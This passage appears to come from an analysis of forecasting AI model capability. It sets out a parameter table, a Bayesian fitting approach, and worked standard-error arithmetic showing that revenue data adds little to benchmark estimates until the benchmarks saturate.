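| Effect of capability on use (*β*) | jumps in use after model launches | slower effects on large firms |
| Serving capacity (*S*) | estimates of the world's chips | the share that serves customers |
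| Release delay (*L*) | dates of a few early tests | the delay for other models |

An analyst could fit the equations with a Bayesian method, starting with a plausible range for each quantity and using data to narrow it where possible. Comparing the ranges before and after would show which results came from evidence. If the range for *M* hardly changed, for example, any forecast that relied on *M* would rest on the analyst's opinion. The data would not narrow the range for the AI Futures Project's revenue threshold at all.

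Revenue would add little to the estimate of capability while benchmarks still work. The 90% interval for a leading model's ECI implies a standard error of about 2 points. If adoption and capacity can easily make revenue twice or half what the 15-point formula predicts, an estimate based on revenue can easily be off by 4.5 ECI points. A factor of two is realistic, since Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly twice what the formula would have predicted from the last quarter of 2025. Combining benchmarks and revenue, with more weight on the more precise source, reduces the standard error only from 2 points to 1.8.

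If saturated tests left a standard error of 10 points, adding revenue would reduce it to about 4. Revenue is therefore most useful when the available benchmarks are saturated. The calculation assumes that errors in the two sources are unrelated and that 15 points is the right ratio on average. More months of revenue data would help less than expected, because a chip shortage or a wave of adoption can distort the figures in the same direction for several quarters.
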